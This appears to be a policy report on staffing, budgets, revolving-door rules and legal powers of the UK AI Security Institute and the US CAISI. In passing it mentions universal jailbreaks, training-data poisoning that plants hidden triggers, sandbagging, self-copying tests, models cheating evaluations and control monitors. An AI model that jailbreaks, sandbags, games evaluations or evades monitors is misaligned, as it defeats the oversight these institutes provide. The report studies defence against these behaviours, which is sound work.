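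The Brookings result is mildly reassuring but has little bearing on CAISI. Chief AI officers mainly manage how their own agencies use AI, and few of them would have judged a developer's safety claims. The group is also only 27 people. Even if they were a random sample, a finding that half had taken a certain path would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. And a study of where people went doesn't show whether they treated anyone leniently before they left.

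### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Economists have two rival hypotheses about the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it oversees. The first is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them later. The second is that officials work harder, because a thorough investigation shows future employers how skilled they are. Both assume that officials want good jobs in industry, so counting those who leave doesn't show which is right.

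*Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. The study did not compare their decisions with those of reviewers who stayed, so it does not establish whether the 15 had been more lenient than their colleagues, stricter or no different.

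The evidence from financial regulation mostly favours the second hypothesis. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and their work on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the case named the chief executive. On balance, lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had been tougher. However, the sample contains only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss any investigation that a lawyer dropped early as a favour to a future employer.

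Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of online CVs for *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*. They found more movement in both directions between regulators and banks when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency, more regulators should have moved to banks after periods of weak enforcement. They concluded that banks were paying for knowledge of the rules, which would also give officials who expect to sell that knowledge a reason to make the rules complicated. Their data are at the state level, so they can't show what any individual examiner did.

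*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial firms that hired former regulators. The firms' share prices tended to rise on the news, and measures of their risk fell in the following quarter. This fits the idea that former regulators are good at managing risk. But a firm may hire a former regulator because it has already decided to be more careful, in which case the hire did not cause the fall in risk. Investors might also value the former regulator's contacts as much as their skill.

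The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compared examiners' decisions on applications from law firms that later hired them with their decisions on other applications. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to their future employers, and were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them. Patents from these decisions received fewer citations, which suggests lower quality.

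This study has the best design of the five. Many units of the patent office assign applications to examiners more or less at random, so firms are unlikely to have produced the result by steering good applications to friendly examiners. The study's main weakness is that patent examination is an unusual kind of regulation. Each examiner makes many decisions, and a single doubtful patent rarely attracts attention.

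That difference may explain why the SEC and patent results point in opposite directions. A lawyer who wins a prominent fraud case can point to it when seeking a job, but a patent examiner doesn't build a reputation by rejecting an ordinary application. Officials may be strict when others can see the quality of their work but lenient when a favour is easy to grant and hard to notice.

### What carries over to frontier AI

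When a tester at AISI or CAISI finds dangerous behaviour in a new model, the published report is good evidence of skill, and a developer might well want to hire that tester. But testers also decide which follow-up tests to skip and how strongly to word caveats, and outsiders seldom learn about those choices. Evidence from patents suggests that leniency is more likely in such choices.

The number of employers also matters. An SEC lawyer who is tough on one company can still apply to hundreds of law firms, many of which will admire the work. An alignment researcher who wants to work on frontier models has perhaps half a dozen possible employers and may have tested models from most of them. If only three are hiring, annoying one rules out a third of the researcher's options. The researcher's potential employers are also the developers they criticize, whereas the SEC lawyer can join a law firm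 instead of the company they investigated.

The scarcity of technical experts weakens the incentive for government testers to be lenient towards developers that might hire them, because a good tester will probably receive offers anyway. Leniency helps an official's job prospects only if it makes an offer more likely or more generous. That effect may be quite small for the strongest technical staff, but it could be larger for policy officials, whose value to a company depends more on contacts and goodwill.

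Repeating the patent study on AI is unlikely to settle the question because there are too few comparable decisions. If most testers judged 70 per cent of models acceptable and those who hoped to join a developer accepted 80 per cent, an increase similar to the one in the patent office, a study would need about 290 comparable decisions from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Frontier developers together release far fewer major models than that in a year, and several people share responsibility for each evaluation.

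Voluntary access adds a pressure on officials that the older studies hardly discuss. The SEC can demand documents and the patent office decides whether to grant a patent, but AISI and CAISI depend on developers agreeing to provide models before release. An official may soften a report to keep a developer cooperative, even with no intention of working there. A legal right of access would address this pressure, but a ban on later employment would not.

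### Capture through shared outlook

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen even when the industry offers officials no jobs. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the legal scholar James Kwak (2014), describes a form he calls "cultural capture" and argues that regulators are more likely to adopt an industry's views when they identify with its members, regard them as having high status or know them socially. An official affected in this way may sincerely believe that a lenient decision is correct.

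All three conditions are common in frontier AI. Testers and developers' staff have often studied together, read the same research and worked for the same companies. Both groups also believe that advanced AI could be dangerous, so a developer's safety team seems to testers more like colleagues than people to inspect.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls leaving DeepMind with the impression that most worthwhile safety research needed a developer's models and computing power. Irving now calls that a "bad take" and attributes it partly to "AI lab blinders". Some experiments do need such access, but people who work inside a developer can easily conclude that those are the ones that matter. Irving thinks these blinders, along with company culture and "a dose of groupthink", keep developers' safety work within a fairly narrow range.

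Irving formed that belief without any inducement and changed it only after taking a job elsewhere. This is one person's recollection, from someone about to found an independent research organisation, who has some reason to stress the value of such research. But the account is plausible. If an agency hires most of its alignment researchers from two or three developers, they may check the developers' arguments skilfully without asking whether a different approach was needed.

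Two groups of experts may agree because the evidence is good, so shared beliefs aren't always a sign of capture. An agency can partly test whether capture explains the agreement by giving the same evidence to reviewers with different backgrounds before they have spoken to each other. If researchers from universities and rival developers reach the same judgment, a shared company culture is a less likely explanation.

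### Rules on leaving government

The EU can forbid a former official from taking a job, while the United States mainly restricts what the person may do in that job, and Britain relies on conditions it has little power to enforce.

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2 years for senior civil servants, normally 1 year for others | Permanent, 2 years or 1 year, depending on the matter and the person's role | 2 years |
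| Taking the job | May require approval and a wait | Usually allowed at once | The institution can forbid it |
| Contact with government | Lobbying ban possible; normally 2 years for the most senior | Ban on representing an employer in certain matters | Normally 1-year lobbying ban for senior officials; conditions possible for others |

In Britain, officials below the top grades must apply for approval to join a new employer only under certain conditions, such as having had official dealings with that employer in the last two years or having seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. An AISI researcher who has tested unreleased models from several developers would almost certainly meet both conditions when joining one of them. The department can then impose a waiting period, which must end within two years of the person's last paid day. After consulting the Cabinet Office,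 it can also keep paying the person during the wait.

Breaking the British rules carries no real penalty. Eric Pickles, who chaired the committee that used to advise on these appointments, called it "toothless" (Institute for Government). The government closed the committee in October 2025 and divided its duties between several bodies (Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, 2026). The Civil Service Commission now advises on the most senior civil servants and has begun its first audit of how departments treat lower grades (Markson, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*, 2026). In July 2026 a new ethics watchdog said that the Cabinet Office should consider sanctions for people who break the rules (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026).

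The main American law restricting what officials do after leaving government is section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It permanently bars former officials from representing anyone else before the government in a specific matter, such as an investigation of one company, in which they took part personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year in government. For one year after leaving, senior officials also may not try to influence their former agency on anyone else's behalf. The law does not stop a CAISI scientist from joining OpenAI immediately after leaving and advising colleagues there behind the scenes. It also exempts communications that only provide scientific or technical information, if the agency's procedures allow them.

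The one-year ban generally applies to staff whose basic pay, before any local supplement, is at least 86.5 per cent of level II of the Executive Schedule, or about $197,000 in 2026. Researchers on the standard federal scale have basic pay below this threshold. If Congress let CAISI pay its best experts more, many of them would become subject to the ban.

Former staff of EU institutions must report any new job they intend to start within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it is related to their last three years' work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. The rule also covers contract agents, so the Commission could in principle stop an AI Office specialist from joining a developer they had investigated.

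### Would longer waiting periods help?

A long waiting period would make a developer's job offer less tempting to an official, but would also make government work less attractive to honest researchers who hope to return to industry. There is good evidence that people care about such rules. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (2023), Fisman and colleagues studied American states that restricted lobbying by former legislators. After the restrictions took effect, fewer new candidates ran for office and sitting members were less likely to leave.

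Federal employees respond to such restrictions too. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found that unusually many of them earned just below the salary at which the one-year American ban begins. In agencies with broad powers and frequent dealings with well-paid industries, about a third of regulators were holding down their pay to avoid the ban, giving up around 5 per cent of what they could have earned. These officials also issued fewer and less costly rules, which supports the worry about leniency. Neither study covers AI researchers, but those who can earn several times their government salary elsewhere have more reason than most to avoid restrictions.

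An unpaid one-year wait after leaving AISI would cost an AI researcher $825,000 in salary and equity, based on the developer's pay in the earlier four-year comparison. That is more than twice the roughly $351,000 in salary the researcher would earn from two years at AISI. If AISI kept paying its normal salary during the wait, the researcher would still lose about $650,000.

The same wait would be a weak deterrent to a dishonest official. Someone willing to alter a finding in return for a ten-year career at a developer would still have nine years of it left. The wait would mostly burden honest officials, and it would probably discourage some of the agency's best candidates from applying.

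The argument for a short wait is stronger. A tester who has just studied OpenAI's unreleased model should not move straight to Anthropic, because OpenAI would then have good reason to refuse AISI access next time. What the tester knows loses much of its value once the model is public, often within a few months. AISI could therefore require a paid wait of about three months for people who had recently handled secrets belonging to a competitor of their new employer. For a researcher on £130,000 a year, this would cost the government £32,500 in salary.

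An agency should act before an official leaves, to protect the decisions they make while still in the job. American officials already have to withdraw from matters affecting a company while they are negotiating a job with it. AISI could require staff to report any job approach from a developer, then move them off that developer's models and ask a colleague to recheck their recent work. A one-year lobbying ban is reasonable for policy officials, who can use their contacts as soon as they change jobs, if the ban has no exception as wide as the one in McGregor's terms.

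## Staffing of the UK AI Security Institute

AISI has more freedom over pay and recruitment than most of the British civil service, and has used it to build a technical staff of more than 100. It is probably the best available test of whether a government can assemble a large staff who understand frontier AI. It grew quickly and found flaws that developers then fixed, but most of its senior leadership changed within about a year, and it still cannot require a developer to give it access to a model.

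### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, modelled on the group that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Ian Hogarth became chair in June and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The department then employed one full-time researcher with a background in frontier AI.

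Hogarth's priority was to hire people who had done frontier research, whether or not they knew anything about government. The taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of research experience, which rose from about 50 in September 2023 to 150 by the end of October. This is an odd measure because it gives ten years in a university department more weight than two years of training large models at OpenAI, though the time at OpenAI may be more useful for judging a developer's claims. The early recruits came from both universities and AI companies, including Yarin Gal, who joined from Oxford as research director, and Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI.

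The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In May 2024 the government announced an office in San Francisco, where most developers are based. There, AISI could recruit people who didn't want to leave the city.

Support from the prime minister's office made this growth much easier. A new unit in a ministry normally has to accept the department's rules on pay, hiring and computing, and has little to offer in exchange for an exemption. AISI could point to a prime minister who wanted results within months. It got its own technical pay scale and, later, the Class Approvals for senior recruits. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that other officials tend to give a unit more freedom when it has used unusual freedom to produce results. He thought AISI had less trouble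 with government procedure by the end than at the start.

AISI has kept this support under three prime ministers. Keir Starmer chose Leung as his AI adviser, and his successor, Andy Burnham, has credited Sunak with creating a "global asset". But much of AISI's freedom depends on political support, and a prime minister with less interest in AI could let the ordinary rules apply again.

### Headcount

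AISI's published figures cover technical staff, who include engineers as well as researchers.

| Date | Technical staff | Name at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Foundation Model Taskforce |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | AI Safety Institute |
| August 2025 | About 90 | AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | More than 100 | AI Security Institute |

The latest figure comes from the annual report of AISI's parent department, DSIT (2026), which covers the year to 31 March 2026. AISI gave the same figure on its website in July. The figure excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams, so the technical share of the whole organisation is unclear.

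Growth appears to have slowed. AISI added about 60 technical staff in the 15 months to August 2025, or four a month. If it had only just passed 100 by July 2026, it had added about one a month since August. But "more than 100" could also mean 130, in which case growth hardly slowed. Even 100 is large for this kind of work. The government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI's testing team was the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

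Turnover is harder to assess. British departments usually report it for their whole workforce, which would hide what happens in a unit as small as AISI. The best clue is the length of AISI's contracts. The 15 senior people it hired through Class Approvals in 2025 have 24-month terms that expire between April and September 2027. This is in the middle of Britain's year as G20 president, when the government plans to rely heavily on AISI's advice. AISI can keep these people if they win a permanent job in open competition or if the Civil Service Commission agrees to an extension, but it would be wise to settle this well before their terms expire.

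During 2025–26, DSIT raised its rating of the likelihood that it would fail to build enough skills across its whole workforce, particularly digital ones, from "possible" to "likely". But it lowered the expected impact from high to medium and said it was still attracting the recruits it needed.

### Budget

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported funding of £66 million per financial year. It also listed priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing and the ability to award over £15 million in grants. The settlement for the four years from April 2026 gives AISI £240 million, according to DSIT, an average of £60 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million on 24 October. If AISI spends that over the same four years, its average budget will rise to £90 million a year.

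A researcher in the middle of AISI's second-highest pay level costs about £170,000 a year, including pension and payroll tax. A hundred of them would cost £17 million, roughly a quarter of the £66 million, and many technical staff earn less. The rest has to cover all other staff, computing, grants and outside contractors. If AISI spent the whole October increase on hiring at the same cost per person, it could afford more than 170 additional researchers.

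AISI's technical staffing is therefore probably limited more by the salary it can offer any one person, and by the number of suitable people willing to accept it, than by its total budget. A larger budget could help AISI offer higher salaries only if the government also raised the top of the pay scale.

The October package will also create two competitors for the kinds of specialists that AISI's biology and cyber teams employ. It includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, which could exceed its public funding.

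In November, the Budget allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Only part of that goes to AISI.

### Teams

The AI Security Institute lists seven examples of its research areas:

- cyber misuse, or how much AI systems help with cyberattacks;
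- safeguards against misuse;
- alignment;
- control, which means overseeing AI systems safely even if they are somewhat misaligned;
- autonomy, including whether models can do AI research, copy themselves or evade control;
- AI's influence on people's views;
- the resilience of society as AI spreads.

The institute also tests models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. If 100 people were spread evenly over these eight subjects, each subject would have 12 or 13 people. A team of that size can do serious research, but losing two senior people could badly weaken it.

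The teams do different kinds of work because some risks are better understood than others. Irving helped start a single team for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. AISI later split the team up. For biological misuse, developers broadly agree on the threat and have working safeguards, so AISI's staff can try to break them. When AISI began its research on control, no developer had defences, so its researchers had to invent some and attack them in simulated contests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this type. Irving calls alignment "subtler still".

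AISI can hire skilled attackers to test existing safeguards, even if they have no theory of how AI might go wrong. For alignment and control, it needs researchers who can decide what to test before there is agreement on what the dangers are, and there are far fewer of them than skilled attackers.

### Changes at the top

Four of AISI's most senior people left their posts or took smaller roles between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026.

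The department promoted Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, to interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Transformer expected the choice to confirm AISI's focus on national security and strengthen its ties with the intelligence agencies. By November 2026, Beaumont was no longer in charge, and AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street.

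Irving announced in May 2026 that he would step back to an advisory role. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her decision to personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Gal is also a former research director. In June, AISI still listed another research director, the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield.

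None of the four is known to have left for a developer. Ilott moved up within the department, and Irving and Leung gave family or personal reasons. Higher pay might not have kept any of them. These changes are therefore not evidence that developers are outbidding AISI for its leaders, although they may well be outbidding it for less senior staff.

The changes nonetheless matter for AISI's expertise. Irving and Leung had both worked at frontier developers, and both now work for AISI only part-time. Beaumont came from intelligence and de Zoete from politics and business. People with those backgrounds may be better at running a public body, and the technical teams beneath them still include former OpenAI and DeepMind staff. But first-hand knowledge of how developers work helps in deciding which risks deserve a new team and when to raise an ambiguous result with the prime minister. Irving evidently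 thought AISI was short of people with that knowledge. He urged experienced research directors to apply and told them he would "love for you to come and do my job".

### What the staff produce

AISI's most distinctive work is testing models before their release. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that it had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test safeguards against biological misuse and found dozens of vulnerabilities. These included new universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question.

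Developers' own accounts are evidence of AISI's technical skill. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic credited AISI and its American counterpart with finding a jailbreak so serious that the company restructured part of its defences. These acknowledgements are stronger evidence than AISI's own totals, since a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults in its product. However, they also make the developers look open to scrutiny, and companies are less likely to publicise findings they chose to ignore.

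Ministers tend to cite the number of flaws. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister said that AISI's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities. Such totals need careful interpretation. Beaumont mentions 62,000 vulnerabilities found in AI agents with the security company Gray Swan. These were successful attempts to make agents break their rules, out of about 1.8 million made in a public competition, and many used similar tricks. The share of serious flaws that developers fixed before release would be a better measure, but neither AISI nor the companies publish it.

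AISI also publishes research that doesn't depend on testing a new product. One experiment with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*, measured how well AI systems persuade people. A study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in both a small model and one more than 20 times larger. AISI has also built tests for early signs that models could copy themselves, and has worked on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarised two years of results.

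More people may use AISI's software than read its papers. Several other national institutes, as well as independent evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, its free program for building and running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Shared tools reduce the number of experts each government needs, because a smaller institute can adapt a test that AISI's engineers already built. But a flaw in a widely used test could mislead several governments at once.

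Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective", though their evidence for the vulnerabilities AISI has found is the department's own annual report. The case for AISI's technical competence is good even without their judgment. It is harder to tell whether its work has made released models much safer, because nobody can observe what developers would have released without it.

### The directors' letter of November 2026

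On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, which was published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read two passages from it to a parliamentary committee, and the MP who had questioned him published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far the process would go. In the second, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI could outgrow people's ability to "oversee and control" it unless something changed.

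These passages are about the world's capacity to oversee AI. Neither mentions AISI's staffing, but both have obvious consequences for it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. AISI employs many of the people who do that measuring for the British government. If developers released major models twice as often and each took as much work to test, AISI would need twice as many testers or could do only half as much on each model. AI can take over some of the testing, but AISI would then have to check its work.

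The prime minister responded by giving AISI more work. It is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, scheduled for mid-December, and to offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham also offered its help to companies that want independent evaluations. The technical staff who test new models will have to do part of all this work.

### Strains on the staff

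In September 2026, the Financial Times reported stress and burnout among AISI's staff. The extent of the problem is hard to judge without figures for sick leave or resignations, but the nature of the work makes the report plausible.

Testing before release is urgent because results are much less useful after launch. When AISI and its American counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they cautioned that they had limited time and resources. Time pressure has probably grown since. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had once allowed testers several months, was giving some of its staff and outside groups only days.

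An agency with enough staff on average can still be badly overworked at times. Suppose AISI has 40 people for pre-release tests and each test takes ten of them three weeks. It could handle four models at once and nearly 70 a year, far more than developers release. But developers often launch rival models within weeks of each other. If six arrived in the same three weeks, the team would have work for 60 people. Because AISI cannot postpone launches, its staff would have to work longer hours or drop some tests.

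New staff would help only after experienced testers had trained them. AISI could relieve the pressure on its staff sooner by asking developers for earlier notice of launches, or by declining some requests from ministers and foreign governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They say AISI should not become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services. But their proposals would also give it new work, including helping British testing companies to grow and setting requirements for public contracts.

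### Access by goodwill

AISI has agreements with the major developers but no legal right to see their models, so its access can be interrupted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

If a developer normally offered a model two weeks before launch, a 17-day interruption in early access could cover the whole testing period. AISI's staff could still study released models and work on new methods, but few people would join AISI mainly to test products already available to the public. Losing early access would therefore damage recruitment as well as oversight.

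AISI's joint research with the companies it tests adds to the pressure to keep those companies cooperative. Its partnership with Google DeepMind, which it expanded in late 2025, provides for shared data and joint publications, including work on monitoring models' written reasoning. Researchers learn things from such projects that a formal inspection might miss, but they also have more to lose from a dispute with the company, because a harsh report could end their project.

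### Should AISI have legal powers?

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the government would make developers' voluntary agreements legally binding and make AISI independent of ministers. Two years later it had done neither. The interruption to AISI's access renewed discussion of these plans, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

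One of the four principles for AI that Burnham set out on 30 November is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. He told the committee that these experts might work inside the companies. However, the Prime Minister's Office announced no new powers for AISI and asked the companies to cooperate.

If AISI placed two experts inside each of six developers, it would use about an eighth of a technical staff of 100. These experts would learn a great deal but would also be the staff most exposed to cultural capture, so AISI would need to rotate them and have colleagues in London check their conclusions.

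A legal right of access would protect AISI if a developer lost interest in cooperating, but it would help less in a dispute like September's. Most leading developers are American, and a company facing conflicting demands from the US and British governments would probably obey the US government. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but a developer might respond by launching there later. British users would then have to wait for the model while still being exposed to its effects on cybersecurity. The right of access would be more useful if the two governments first agreed on how to share the testing.

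Some people fear that compelling developers to cooperate would make them less open. Developers now give AISI more information than a cautious lawyer would, including knowledge of how they build models. A statute would have to list what they must provide, and their lawyers might treat the list as a maximum. The concern is reasonable, but developers would still have other reasons to cooperate under a new law. AISI finds flaws they want to fix, and a good result from a government tester helps them sell their products.

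There is little direct evidence on how legal powers would affect AISI's recruitment. Researchers who take a large pay cut usually do so to have influence, and guaranteed access would make AISI's offer of influence more credible. Testers might also find the job more satisfying if companies had to respond to their findings. But if AISI could block or punish companies, its staff would spend more time preparing evidence that could survive a legal challenge and less on open-ended research. AISI would also need rules on staff shareholdings as strict as the EU AI Office's. It might have to give up some of the quick, informal hiring that built its staff, because companies could challenge a decision by questioning how the official who made it was hired.

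The effect would therefore depend on which powers Parliament chose. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, part of the Department for Transport, is a useful model. It can demand evidence and enter sites, but it doesn't prosecute or punish anyone. Its inspectors include experienced pilots and engineers who want to find out why aircraft crash. Parliament could similarly give AISI a right to see models and internal test results, and leave any decision to restrict a model to a minister or a separate regulator. AISI's researchers would then have the access they value, and most of them wouldn't have to become enforcement officers. However, the authority gap would remain until the government decided who should act on their findings.

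## Staffing of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI does much the same work as AISI with about a third of the staff. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff, who include the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, are widely thought to be among the best in Washington. But CAISI has never had the large budget or steady support from the head of government that helped AISI grow. It has had no permanent director since July 2026.

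### Two changes of name

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023, within NIST. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help it develop guidelines and standards, but Elon Musk's companies did not. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety but left the institute in place.

A month later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. According to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, the institute was particularly threatened because the cuts targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts a year, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Any young agency that hires quickly has this weakness. CAISI's recent recruits could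 face it too, since NIST may give them a one-year trial period.

The institute survived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and shifted its focus to national security and foreign models. It continued to run evaluations, although many people had expected it to promote AI instead of testing it, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI.

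In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. NIST also uses it as the title of its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September. The center tests commercial models, so its new name could mislead people in the field, who normally use the term for systems far more capable than humans.

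NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, looks for backdoors in foreign systems, and represents American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The list doesn't include checking whether American models reliably do what their developers intend. CAISI's staff do some work on this, including research on models that cheat in evaluations, but a new director could drop it without neglecting any listed duty.

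### The budget, and two comparisons with Britain

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to government computer systems. The loan covered 2025 and 2026, so it added about $5 million a year and brought the 2026 total to about $15 million.

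Transformer reported in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The figures differ mainly because Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press did not. At $1.35 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and 8.9 times its $10 million without it. The Associated Press may also have used AISI's average of £60 million a year under its current settlement, or $81 million, which is 8.1 times $10 million.

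The eightfold figure is now the better one, because the loan period ended with the US fiscal year on 30 September 2026. The gap may widen, since AISI will have about twelve times CAISI's $10 million if it spends its additional £120 million evenly over four years.

### What a fully staffed centre would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It listed the tasks that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives CAISI, spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations, and estimated the annual cost of two versions of the centre. A "limited" centre, at $26 million, could run basic evaluations of new models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" centre, at $84 million, could carry out every task in the plan.

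The calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, the 2025 ceiling on the standard federal scale. IFP multiplies this by 1.8, to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs, and gets about $350,000 per person. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent of it for computing. Each post therefore costs

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $455,000.

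Dividing each budget by this figure gives the approximate staff it would support.

| | Appropriation only | With the loan | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | $15 million | $26 million | $84 million |
| Implied staff | 22 | 33 | 57 | 185 |
| Implied computing budget | $0.7 million | $1.0 million | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |

The government's figures are close to IFP's. The administration's 2027 budget request sought an additional $16.05 million for CAISI and 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That is about $472,000 a post, although some of the posts could be elsewhere in NIST.

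IFP's model is weakest on pay because it uses one salary for everyone. IFP acknowledges that this salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Senior researchers are the people CAISI finds hardest to recruit, so an equipped centre could have the money for 185 people and still fail to attract the ten or twenty who know how developers train frontier models.

IFP also assumes that most evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who built them can move to other work. Anthropic and METR struggled in 2026 to find tests hard enough for new Claude models, which makes this assumption doubtful. Developing evaluations and standards is already the largest of IFP's four main costs, at $24.6 million, and that work will not taper off if CAISI has to replace its tests every year.

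The $5.7 million computing budget looks adequate for testing finished models. In one of CAISI's simulated cyberattacks, a model can process up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in a single attempt. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt of that length costs $1,000, so the budget would pay for 5,700 attempts. It would pay for little training if CAISI wanted to develop its own models, for example to study how hidden misalignment develops.

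IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter, and that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of its government budget. The $850 million figure seems too high. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion and American federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so the American equivalent of AISI's £66 million would be about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. Even $350 million is more than 20 times what CAISI had in 2026.

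### Headcount

CAISI probably had about 30 employees in mid-2026. Transformer reported that AISI, which then had just over 100 technical staff, had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If Transformer was comparing technical staff, CAISI had at most about 33. A budget of $15 million would also fund about 33 posts at IFP's cost per post. The White House science office, a small policy unit with no laboratory, also has 33 posts.

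These estimates may agree partly by chance. CAISI can borrow people from elsewhere in NIST, and Transformer may have been comparing total staff. The number could also have fallen since. The Associated Press reported in November that people had left CAISI, without saying how many. At IFP's cost per post, $10 million would pay for only about 22 people.

If CAISI has 30 people and five or six of them work in management and support, about four are left for each of its subjects: cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models, standards, and agreements with industry. AISI has 12 or 13 per subject. Losing one specialist could end a line of work at CAISI.

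### The missing director

Most of the known departures have been among CAISI's leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. In April 2026, Collin Burns led CAISI for four days before the administration replaced him with Chris Fall. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting director.

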